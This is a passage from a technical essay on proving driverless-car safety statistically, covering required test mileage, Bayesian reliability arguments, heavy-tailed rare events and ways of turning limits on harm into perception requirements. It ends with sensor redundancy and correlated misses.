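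|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given no such events in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20 per cent lower and the test should have an 80 per cent chance of showing it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

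Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) calls the 400-year figure "silly" because nothing limits a fleet to 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Jones is right that a larger fleet can cover the miles sooner. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, and at their recent pace they would have passed 275 million in July.

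Waymo may still not have passed the test, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. Its published total of about three crashes with serious injury or death does not show how many were fatal. If one was, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. If all three were, it rises to about 711 million.

The calculation also assumes that the same system drives every mile. Waymo changed its software many times over those miles, and its August 2025 release introduced the fault that made cars drive on past school buses. Miles driven before that release could not have revealed the fault. A strict tester would restart the count after every significant update, and the update for construction zones finished only on 29 June 2026.

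Conditions must also stay the same. Kalra and Paddock were considering cars that could drive anywhere, so their benchmark covers all US roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles. Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas and mostly from ordinary streets, so they are weak evidence about freeways.

Waymo has driven enough miles to support claims about injuries and crashes, so its comparison with human drivers is convincing for those outcomes on the streets it covers. Even if it passed the test for deaths, that would establish only an average, which can hide a repeated error.

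Jones was answering a message from Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London. Strigini accepts that it is normally wrong to assume the system doesn't change. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that would fail even under ideal conditions, with every mile fully relevant, is certainly too optimistic.

### The limits of testing and fixing

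Two papers from 1993 made the general argument before anyone applied it to driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers flight software that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

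Developers usually fix faults as they find them, and a "reliability growth model" extrapolates the resulting improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough, but the last one would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

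Testing inputs faster than they arrive in real use helps only some systems. If software receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time drops to 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing saves little time. A driverless car's cameras and lidar also deliver many frames a second. But the car meets a closed lane only occasionally, so a simulator could run through closures much faster than the car would encounter them.

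Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something an observer can hold beliefs about and update. If the observer starts with no information and the software runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

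R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To be equally confident about the next billion hours, an observer must first see it run for a billion hours without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini examined other evidence, such as a developer's record with similar products. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its projects and the observer had no prior view of it, the probability that the eleventh will succeed is 11/12. The remaining 1/12 chance of missing the target is large when the target is one in a billion. Combining a good record with a failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but they judged that the improvement is not dramatic.

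The argument in both papers concerns what anyone can demonstrate before the software is in wide use, and neither paper shows that very reliable software is impossible. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubts were whether the simulation accurately represented real operation and whether the oracle, which judges each result, could be trusted.

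### What a prior belief can add

Developers usually know something about a system's safety before testing it, because they have inspected the design, run simulations and perhaps verified a simple backup system. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has a good basis for choosing all those probabilities. An analyst who picks a distribution for convenience therefore adds assumptions, which can determine the answer when the test contains few or no failures.

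Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states two things:

- the probability θ that the car already meets an engineering goal, a failure rate of ε or lower
- the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, given hazards such as a burst tyre.

Many distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. For a clean test, this worst case puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the claimed limit p, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. After n clean miles, confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

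θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as p and set the goal ε a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million lies between the two, although their "95 per cent confidence" describes the severity of the test, not the probability that the claim is true.

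The assessor was already 90 per cent sure that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers. The 69 million miles of driving only raised confidence in a much weaker claim from 90 to 95 per cent. By the same formula, reaching 99 per cent would take about 222 million miles, and no amount of clean driving could support a claim stronger than the original goal.

A death during the test greatly increases the mileage required. After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. The method requires more because it assumes the worst case, which after a death is that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect. Under that assumption, even one death is strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal.

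The method can also handle software updates. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The new version needs another 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. Waymo's experience in August 2025 is a reason not to assume 99 per cent confidence automatically.

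*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that strong prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. A safety case would then have to justify that confidence separately. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. This is reasonable for mechanical faults and obvious obstacles, but less convincing for context misreadings, because a simple subsystem that checks for objects ahead would detect no problem in an empty closed lane.

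Fleet operators also need to record what kinds of errors occurred, not only how many. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either accepts a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their illustration, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. They show that if a log records only that there were four errors, an analyst who tries to use it cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

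### Surprises that rarely repeat

Road testing also lets engineers find and fix faults, and a fleet might become safe that way even if nobody could prove it statistically. Koopman argues that this can be slow when the risk has a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many kinds of rare event that together they account for much of the risk.

Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes everything that goes wrong.

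| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met during the test | Practically all | About 1 per cent |
| Rate after all the fixes | Close to zero | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |

In the second scenario, the developer makes about 1,000 successful fixes, but the car is hardly safer. Halving the original rate would take about 69 billion miles of driving.

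Koopman invented these numbers, and one slide in the presentation has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". There is some evidence from conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. They also describe a command and control system whose testers fixed faults as they appeared. Frequent faults appear first, so later fixes remove less and less risk. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

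The argument depends on how far each fix generalises. In Koopman's second world, every fix removes one kind of surprise. If each removed a hundred related kinds, 1,000 fixes could eliminate the whole tail, but if each removed ten, the rate would improve only to one surprise per 1.11 million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the argument, Koopman agrees that engineers can make progress by using observed cases to imagine whole classes of unusual situations.

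In a more recent essay, Koopman also warns that retraining on a difficult case may not correct the behaviour. He cites a March 2026 press report about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He suspects that networks trained to do the whole driving task at once may be especially hard to correct, but he calls this speculation.

A developer can get some idea of the tail of rare errors by counting how often each kind repeats. If the same few surprises keep returning, there may be few kinds left to find, but if nearly every surprise is new, the next one will probably be new as well. The count depends on how engineers group events. Waymo's closed-lane entries could be one kind of error that several fixes failed to eliminate, which would suggest a problem with the fixes, or several kinds that each needed a different fix, which would suggest a heavy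 tail.

### Choosing the tests

Developers can save time by skipping the uneventful miles. Mcity (2019), a test centre at the University of Michigan, proposed concentrating on the scenarios behind the most common crashes, checking basic driving competence and adding extreme cases. In scenario-based testing, an analyst divides driving into types of situation and adds up their risks:

risk per mile = sum over scenarios of (encounters per mile × probability of harm per encounter)

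A test track or simulator can present hundreds of closures in the time a car on the road takes to meet one. Adding up the risk from each scenario gives the correct total only if the list includes every scenario that matters, the frequencies are accurate, and the tests resemble the road. Koopman objects that closed courses and simulation test only "things you have thought of". Salako and Muhammad describe a related criticism, that scenario testing needs firmer statistical rules for deciding when to stop and estimating how much risk remains.

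Importance sampling makes a simulation more efficient by generating difficult cases more often than they occur in reality and then correcting for the difference. If real situations have probability f(x) and the simulator generates them with probability g(x), the estimated failure rate after n simulations is

(1/n) × sum of f(x)/g(x) over the simulations that fail

Suppose one real closure in 1,000 has badly placed cones, but a simulator places them badly in half of its 10,000 closures. The software misreads 250 of those 5,000 closures, or 5 per cent, and none of the other 5,000. The estimated rate in real traffic is 0.001 × 0.05, or one misreading in 20,000 closures. A simulation with realistic proportions would have included only about ten closures with badly placed cones, and probably no misreadings.

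The estimate is proportional to the assumed frequency of badly placed cones, so it would be ten times higher if one real closure in 100 had them. By the rule of three, 5,000 ordinary closures without a misreading rule out only misreading rates above about one in 1,700, which is twelve times the estimated total. The figure of one in 20,000 therefore assumes that ordinary closures are safe for reasons the simulation did not test.

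Testing on simulated images also leaves doubt. If a simulator draws every cone clean and upright, the tests will not show how a detector responds to dirty cones lying on their sides, and no statistical correction can make up for those missing cases.

Testers can also search deliberately for failures without trying to estimate a rate. They may blur images, add haze or look for combinations that confuse a detector. Koopman shows examples of a detector missing one person standing next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. Searching this way is often the quickest way to find something to fix. But finding 50 failures does not show how often they occur on the road, and testers who find none may have looked in the wrong places. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* calls this kind of search debug testing and distinguishes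 it from assessment testing, which aims to measure reliability.

### From single images to an error rate

The same work proposes an assessment method that could supply the prior confidence needed for conservative Bayesian inference. The method estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels the next random input. The estimate uses the operational profile (how likely each input is in use) and local robustness (how often the classifier gives the right label when an input changes slightly).

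An assessor divides the possible inputs into small regions and uses recorded data to estimate how likely an input is to fall in each one. The assessor then generates slightly altered images within a region and measures the share that the classifier gets wrong. The overall error rate is

λ = sum over regions of (probability of the region × share misclassified within it)

Here is an invented example for an underwater vehicle, with three broad conditions standing in for many small regions.

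| Condition | Share of images | Share misclassified | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 70 per cent | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000007 |
| Murky water | 29 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00029 |
| Glare from the vehicle's lamp | 1 per cent | 1 in 20 | 0.0005 |

The total is about 8 errors in 10,000 images, most of them from the rarest condition. If the recorded data contained no glare, the estimate would fall to 3 in 10,000 even though the vehicle had not changed.

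Labelling thousands of altered images by hand would be impractical, so the method relies on a property called r-separation. In the image datasets that earlier researchers studied, images with different true labels were always at least a distance 2r apart, measured by differences in their pixels. The method can therefore give any image within r of a labelled one the same label. The distance r was typically three to seven times larger than the changes robustness tests usually make, which leaves some margin.

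One of the method's case studies is a simulated autonomous underwater vehicle that uses a trained network to interpret camera images. The assessors use the training dataset to approximate what the vehicle will see, and they estimate the network's robustness around each image. They then include the resulting error rate in a safety analysis of the whole vehicle, alongside other faults such as a failed propeller. The assessors should count only the misclassifications that matter for safety.

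The method makes good use of robustness tests, which alone do not show how often a vehicle will meet the inputs that confuse it. The method's weakest point is the operational profile. Images have so many pixels that any dataset covers a tiny part of what a camera could record, and a training set is an especially risky substitute for the real world. For the early perception system that had trouble with yellow clothing, a profile built from its training images would probably have given almost no weight to rain and construction zones.

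Context misreadings also pose a problem because the image alone may not determine the correct label. After a police officer tells a car to wait and then disappears behind a truck, the camera may record the same view as at an intersection where nobody gave an order. The images are identical but the correct responses differ, so r is zero. An assessor would need to apply the method to sequences of events, where it is much harder to define a small change that leaves the correct response the same.

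### Reporting what the tests covered

A system can also score well on average because the test contains few dangerous conditions. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a procedure for revealing such gaps. RISC stands for "risk-informed slice coverage", and a slice is a named subset of the test data, such as night scenes or pedestrians near parked cars.

Engineers list the dangerous conditions, optionally with suggestions from a language model. Each condition defines a slice of the data. The engineers give each slice a weight that rises with the severity of a missed hazard, how often the condition occurs, how hard it is to detect and how likely good average results are to create false confidence. They then use simple signals such as image brightness to assign frames to slices. They put the frames with the highest total weights into a small test set and state in the final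 report which slices had too little data.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 urban driving images with a small, widely used object detector. Being partly hidden by a vehicle had the highest weight, 0.23, followed by darkness at 0.19 and small or distant pedestrians at 0.15. Of the 200 frames the procedure selected, 98.5 per cent contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0 per cent of 200 random frames and 35.0 per cent of 200 chosen by a simple rule.

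Most of that improvement comes from the definition of a discovery. A frame counts as a discovery only if it belongs to at least one risk slice, and 634 of the 1,000 frames belong to none. Even if the detector missed somebody in every image, a random sample would score only about 37 per cent on average, and the actual random sample came close to that. The detector also missed a larger share of pedestrians in the random frames (95.5 per cent) than in the selected ones (87.3 per cent). Hüger says the discovery rate is not an unbiased measure of performance, but it is also a poor measure of how well the selection finds failures.

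Another weakness is that Hüger used the detector being tested to assign frames to the slices for small, crowded and partly hidden pedestrians. If the detector missed everyone in a frame, none of those slices would include that frame, although it might contain the most dangerous errors. Hüger acknowledges that the labels and the detector may fail together. A separate detector or human labels would reduce the problem.

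The reporting rule is more useful than the headline result. Only two of the 1,000 frames were night scenes, and three had strong glare. The selected set included both night scenes but none of the frames with glare. Even finding every pedestrian in the two night frames would have ruled out only error rates above about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A safety case that gives the overall score without those counts could make a daytime test look like evidence about driving at night.

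The language model's output had also included a slice for interactions at pedestrian crossings, but Hüger dropped it because simple signals could not identify it reliably. It was probably the closest of the proposed slices to a context misreading, since it concerns what pedestrians and cars are about to do. Brightness and box sizes are easy to compute, but a tool that could reliably pick out crossings or lane closures that the system had misunderstood would have to solve much of the perception problem itself.

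## How does a limit on harm become a requirement on perception?

An acceptance criterion limits deaths or injuries per hour, but engineers who train a detector count the objects it misses in a set of images. Salay and colleagues found that earlier safety arguments for automated driving gave few details of the reasoning that connects the two measures. They take an example from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which includes sample claims that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The templates do not show how the second figure affects the first.

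### From injuries to misses

The two figures are connected by a multiplication:

harm rate = encounter rate × P(miss) × P(collision given a miss) × P(serious injury given a collision)

An encounter is a situation in which missing an object could cause a collision, such as approaching a stopped car. Suppose the criterion allows one serious injury per 100 million hours, and the car has one critical encounter an hour. Half of all misses lead to a collision, and one collision in five causes a serious injury. The allowed probability of a miss is then

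P(miss) = 10⁻⁸ / (1 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 10⁻⁷

or one miss in 10 million encounters. Lala's estimate implicitly set the product of the last two probabilities to 1. Here it is 0.1, which allows ten times as many misses.

A developer can also meet the limit without improving the detector. If driving more slowly cuts the probability of a collision after a miss to 0.1 and the probability of a serious injury to 0.02, the limit allows the car to miss one object in 200,000, fifty times as many as before.

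The example allots the whole limit to one kind of encounter. Salay and colleagues treat the limit as a "risk budget" that the developer divides among hazards. If a car faces 100 kinds of critical encounter, each occurring once an hour, and the developer divides the budget equally among them, the car may miss only one object in a billion.

ISO 21448 includes a version of this step. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the developer derives an acceptance criterion for harm from a benchmark, then derives validation targets that the system must meet to show that it satisfies the criterion. Some perception tasks do not divide neatly into encounters. A car may follow another for an hour, so an hourly failure rate suits that task better than a probability per encounter. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses both measures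 and matches them to the two sets of targets in IEC 61508.

### Missed frames and missed objects

Image accuracy does not give P(miss). *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reports that the best image classifiers failed on about 1 per cent of the images in a standard test. At ten frames a second, that error rate would produce 360 misclassified frames an hour. The tracker fills in short gaps in detection, so the danger depends on how the misses cluster over time.

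Suppose a detector misses a stopped car in 1 per cent of frames, and five misses in a row delay braking dangerously. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing five given frames in a row is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or 1 in 10 billion. If each miss makes the next one 90 per cent likely, the probability is

0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66 per cent. Both detectors have the same accuracy per image, but the second is 66 million times as likely to fail in this way.

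Such a run can start at many points in an encounter. Over five seconds, or 50 frames, the detector with independent misses would lose the car about once in 220 million encounters, while the detector with persistent misses would lose it about once in 28 encounters. To meet the limit of one in 10 million, the first could miss up to 1.9 per cent of frames, but the second could miss only one frame in 36 million if its misses remained as persistent.

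### A stopped car, step by step

Salay and colleagues designed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) to supply the missing connection between a limit on harm and a requirement on perception. It starts with a limit on crashes caused by misperception and breaks that limit down in four steps.

1. Divide the limit among hazardous situations, such as a stopped car ahead, and reserve a share for situations missing from the list.
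2. For each situation, define the pattern of misperceptions that could cause a crash. Then limit how often the situation arises, how often the pattern occurs in it and how often the pattern leads to a crash.
3. Estimate the probability of the pattern separately for conditions that make perception harder, such as crowds or rain.
4. Convert each of those probabilities into a limit on missed frames, which ordinary testing can measure.

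Their case study applies these steps to PointPillars, a published lidar detector, in a car with a top speed of 40 kilometres an hour. The detector processes ten frames a second, and the tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to work out that, in the worst case, a crash follows if the car stops braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames. To cause a crash, the detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames, out of a maximum of 55 during the approach.

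| Scene | Test frames | Car ahead missed | Upper limit (99 per cent confidence) | Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2 per cent | 6.7 per cent | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5 per cent | 11.0 per cent | 1 in 490 |

When each kind of scene is weighted by how often it occurs, the probability of a dangerous pattern is at most about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine-tenths of that figure, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. The test contained only 67 crowded frames, three of them misses, so the upper limit for these scenes is high. Testing on a larger number of crowded scenes might substantially reduce the calculated risk without any change to the detector.

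Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets this situation at every intersection, that intersections are 500 metres apart and that every dangerous pattern ends in a crash. Their final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second of driving, which at 40 kilometres an hour amounts to one crash every 125 hours, or every 3,100 miles. Human drivers have one reported crash every 530,000 miles, by the rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The case study shows how to carry out the reasoning, but its result would not justify putting this detector on the road.

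Those assumptions make the bound pessimistic, but another makes it optimistic. Salay and colleagues treat misses in successive frames as independent, but acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector missed one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame, the probability of a dangerous pattern would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound. Such cars might account for only one or two of the 1,479 ordinary test frames, so they could easily go unnoticed in the test.

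The third step depends on knowing which conditions are difficult. The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* can find some of them by grouping images by features such as weather, street type, time of day and contrast, then calculating the detector's error rate in each group. This may reveal combinations that engineers did not think of, but only combinations of recorded features.

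### Requirements for a trained model

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York that covers the whole development of a trained component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues illustrate its six stages with a stop sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

| Stage | What the developer does in the example |
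|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames when it is within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Translates this into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Removes images with German signs that do not apply in Britain and adds synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | Trains many models and picks one with a good balance between missed and phantom signs |
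| 5. Verification | Tests the model on separate data, including hard cases such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | Repeats the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer, and monitors it in use |

The first two stages turn the limit on harm into a requirement on the detector. The developer decides how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and divides by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance to get the allowed probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate, the car's speed and its braking performance then determine how many frames the detector has to get right, and from what distance. Paterson and colleagues describe this calculation but do not give the figures behind the 95 per cent.

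The second stage loses some of this information. Average precision combines precision, the share of reported objects that are real, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports. Suppose one detector misses each stop sign in one frame in 20, while another never detects one sign in 20 but finds the rest in every frame. Both have a recall of 95 per cent across all frames, and both can score above 0.90 if they report few objects that aren't there. But a car using the second detector may drive past one stop sign in 20. Paterson and colleagues say the developer must show that the chosen score satisfies the original requirements, and they list how to define precise metrics as an open question.

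In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues frame the requirement for a pedestrian detector as a contract. The detector must achieve a guaranteed level of performance if certain assumptions about the surroundings hold, such as how much of a person other objects may hide. Their example limits missed pedestrians and false detections per frame, but uses letters in place of numbers. They mark six points in the argument that need further support, including whether the guaranteed performance is enough to make the whole vehicle safe. They leave that point to the argument about the wider system, where the harm equation would supply the missing numbers.

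Burton and colleagues focus on whether test results support the guarantee. In one experiment, they identified parts of a trained network that respond to the lower half of a pedestrian's body. In 383 street images from Munich, these parts were active for 80 to 85 per cent of the pedestrians, but for 25 per cent or fewer after the researchers masked the lower half. A network that relies on legs may have trouble with people standing behind parked cars, and a test set could include many partly hidden pedestrians but few whose legs are hidden. The experiment gives testers a specific weakness to look for, which a count of misses would not, but it does not show how many more pedestrians the network would miss.

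### Weighting errors by their consequences

Average precision also doesn't reflect how dangerous each miss would be. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) weights each object by its distance, and by how close it will come and how soon if both vehicles keep their present speed and direction. The safety score is the detected objects' share of the total weight. A second score penalises phantom objects, and an overall score combines the two.

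They ran nine detectors on recorded drives and tried 1,500 combinations of cut-offs for distance and time. The new ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations when a detection had to be within half a metre of the object's true position, and in 1,425 when it had to be within four metres. The detector with the best ordinary score lost first place in some of these rankings.

Many of the reversals were between detectors with close scores. In one combination, the usual winner led by 0.722 to 0.717 on average precision and trailed by 0.7895 to 0.7903 on the weighted score. The safety score is also flawed because it credits a detector for the danger it perceives, even if that is an overestimate. Suppose two cars should each have a weight of 0.5. A detector that misses one and overestimates the other's weight as 0.9 gets a safety score of 0.9, although it found only half of the danger.

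Kaul and colleagues found a larger reversal when they measured needless braking. On one dataset, a system with 36,239 phantom cars would have caused 50 per cent more needless braking than a system with 40,172, because its phantoms lasted longer. On their other dataset, the system with fewer phantoms also caused less needless braking. They recommend using their measures to find errors worth examining, but not to certify safety.

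Other papers have added more parts of the harm equation. *EPSM* (2025) includes the severity of the collision that a missed object could cause. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts a detection as unsafe if it places an object's nearest surface too far beyond its true position, since the car would then brake too late. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a dataset that labels how important it is to perceive each object, given how it is moving.

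Another approach is to check whether an error would change the car's path. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) gives a trained planner first the true objects and then the detected ones, and measures how much the planner's predictions of the car's future positions differ. A perfect detector scores zero. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that this score broadly agrees with average precision but behaves differently at intersections, at high speed, at night and in rain.

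Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such scores predict how well a car drives. They drove the same simulated car on 36 urban routes with each of 16 detectors. Average precision had a correlation of 0.903 with the number of collisions (1 would be perfect). Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation to 0.955, but a score based on the average change in the planned path reached only 0.770. The path score may have done worse because it counts every deviation, including harmless ones on an empty road.

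With only 16 detectors, the difference between 0.903 and 0.955 may be partly chance, and Schreier and colleagues warn that a different planner might depend on different information. Their result is still a good reason to check any new score against collisions before relying on it. But even a score that predicts collisions well only ranks detectors, and does not give the miss rate per encounter that the harm equation requires.

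### After the miss

The probability that a miss leads to a collision is harder to measure than the miss itself. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) studies its effect with a model from City, University of London and Intel. In the model, a car switches at random between six states: normal driving, a false alarm, a correctly perceived hazard, an overlooked hazard, a hazard perceived late and an accident. The hazard rate comes from drone recordings of German motorways. At 100 to 130 kilometres an hour, another vehicle came dangerously close about every 18 seconds, for about four seconds on average.

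| Assumption | Probability of an accident in 9,100 hours |
|---|---|
| The car perceives every hazard and always responds safely | 0 |
| The car overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | Almost 2 per cent |
| The car overlooks 5 hazards in 10,000 | 8 per cent |
| The car's safety monitors also fail to prevent an accident after 1 in a million correctly perceived hazards | More than 80 per cent |

Popov and colleagues had no data on how often an overlooked hazard ends in an accident, so they assumed that it happens roughly one to three times in 10,000. Under that assumption, overlooking one hazard in 10,000 adds only about 10⁻⁸ to the probability of an accident per hazard, compared with 10⁻⁶ for the imperfect response. This is why, in the last row, the response to a hazard seems to matter much more than perceiving it. If one overlooked hazard in 100 caused an accident, the two would contribute equally.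 If half did, as in the example at the start of this section, the car would have an accident about every five days of continuous driving.

False alarms barely affected the results, but Popov and colleagues had assumed that at most one in 100,000 would lead to an accident. Their more general conclusion, which does not depend on these choices, is that perception can be allowed to fail more often than the target accident rate, because many failures happen when there is no hazard nearby.

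Whether the modelled car is safe enough depends on which harm the criterion counts. Popov and colleagues begin with a target of one severe accident per 100,000 hours, or a probability of 8.7 per cent over 9,100 hours. The second and third rows of the table both meet this target. They still call the safety in those cases "modest", because they compare it with how far people drive between deaths and injuries.

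### When the right answer is unclear

The harm equation can cover a context misreading if somebody other than the car knows the right answer. A closed lane is a good example, because the road authority decides whether it is closed. If a car meets one closure every 1,000 miles and drives at 60 miles an hour, it meets 0.06 an hour. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one misreading in 50 leads to a crash, and that half of these crashes cause a serious injury. To stay within one serious injury per 100 million hours, the allowed probability of a misreading is

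10⁻⁸ / (0.06 × 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵

or about one closure in 60,000. Claim 2 in the sample safety case allowed one in 10,000, which would be six times too many.

The figure of one crash in 50 misreadings also needs evidence. Waymo's cars entered construction zones and closed lanes 24 times without a collision, which rules out only crash probabilities above about 12 per cent. At 12 per cent, the car could misread at most one closure in 360,000. A developer who wants to use the less strict requirement based on one crash in 50 has to show how often people are in closed lanes and how reliably the car brakes for them.

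ISCaP defines a misperception as a departure from the "ground truth", the correct output for a given frame. In some scenes, there is no authority to consult about what that output is. Reviewers can usually agree on a box around a car, but if three cones stand at the edge of a lane, one may see a closure and another may see equipment that a crew left behind. If reviewers disagree about 1 per cent of scenes, a test against their labels cannot demonstrate an error rate of one in 10 million. A single frame also does not determine the correct output when a police officer's earlier order still applies.

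The consequence-weighted scores described here do not solve this problem, because they cover only objects and their positions. Schreier and colleagues also gave their simulated car the correct lane and the state of the traffic lights, so their experiment could not test whether detection scores predict misreadings of lanes or lights.

Burton and colleagues note that developers often cannot precisely specify the tasks they give to machine learning, and that much of the technique's appeal is that it can learn without a precise specification. Paterson and colleagues similarly say that open environments are particularly hard to describe completely. A developer may therefore have no list of the contexts the car could misread, and no estimate of how often it would encounter them.

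ISCaP reserves part of the risk budget for cases missing from the list. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating that part from a catalogue of pre-crash situations, which leaves out 0.6 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human crashes also apply to automated cars. The assumption is weak for context misreadings, because a situation that people almost always understand will rarely appear in a catalogue of their crashes, even if software often misreads it.

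If nobody has listed a misreading, the developer doesn't know how often the situation arises or how often the car will misread it. The developer can then only reduce the last two factors in the equation, for example by requiring the car to drive slowly near pedestrians, however it interprets the scene.

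## Do more sensors make severe misreadings rare enough?

In the first worked example of the harm equation, a car could miss at most one object in 10 million encounters, far fewer than published detectors miss. Most developers fit several kinds of sensor, partly so that one can detect what another misses. A channel is a set of sensors and software that can detect an object by itself, and a system with more than one channel for the same task is called redundant.

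Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 10,000 encounters, and the car brakes if either reports an obstacle. If they fail independently, the probability that both miss the same object is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁸

or one in 100 million encounters. Two mediocre detectors would together beat the limit by a factor of ten.

This car would also brake for every phantom object reported by either channel. If it waited for both channels to agree, it would brake for fewer phantoms but miss an object whenever either channel did, about once in 5,000 encounters. Three channels with a majority vote can reduce both kinds of error. If their misses were independent, the three-channel system would miss an object about three times in 100 million encounters.

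All these figures depend on independence. If two channels have the same miss rate p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means both channels always miss the same objects. The table shows results for channels that each miss one object in 10,000.

| Correlation | Both channels miss (approximate) |
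|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 17,000 |
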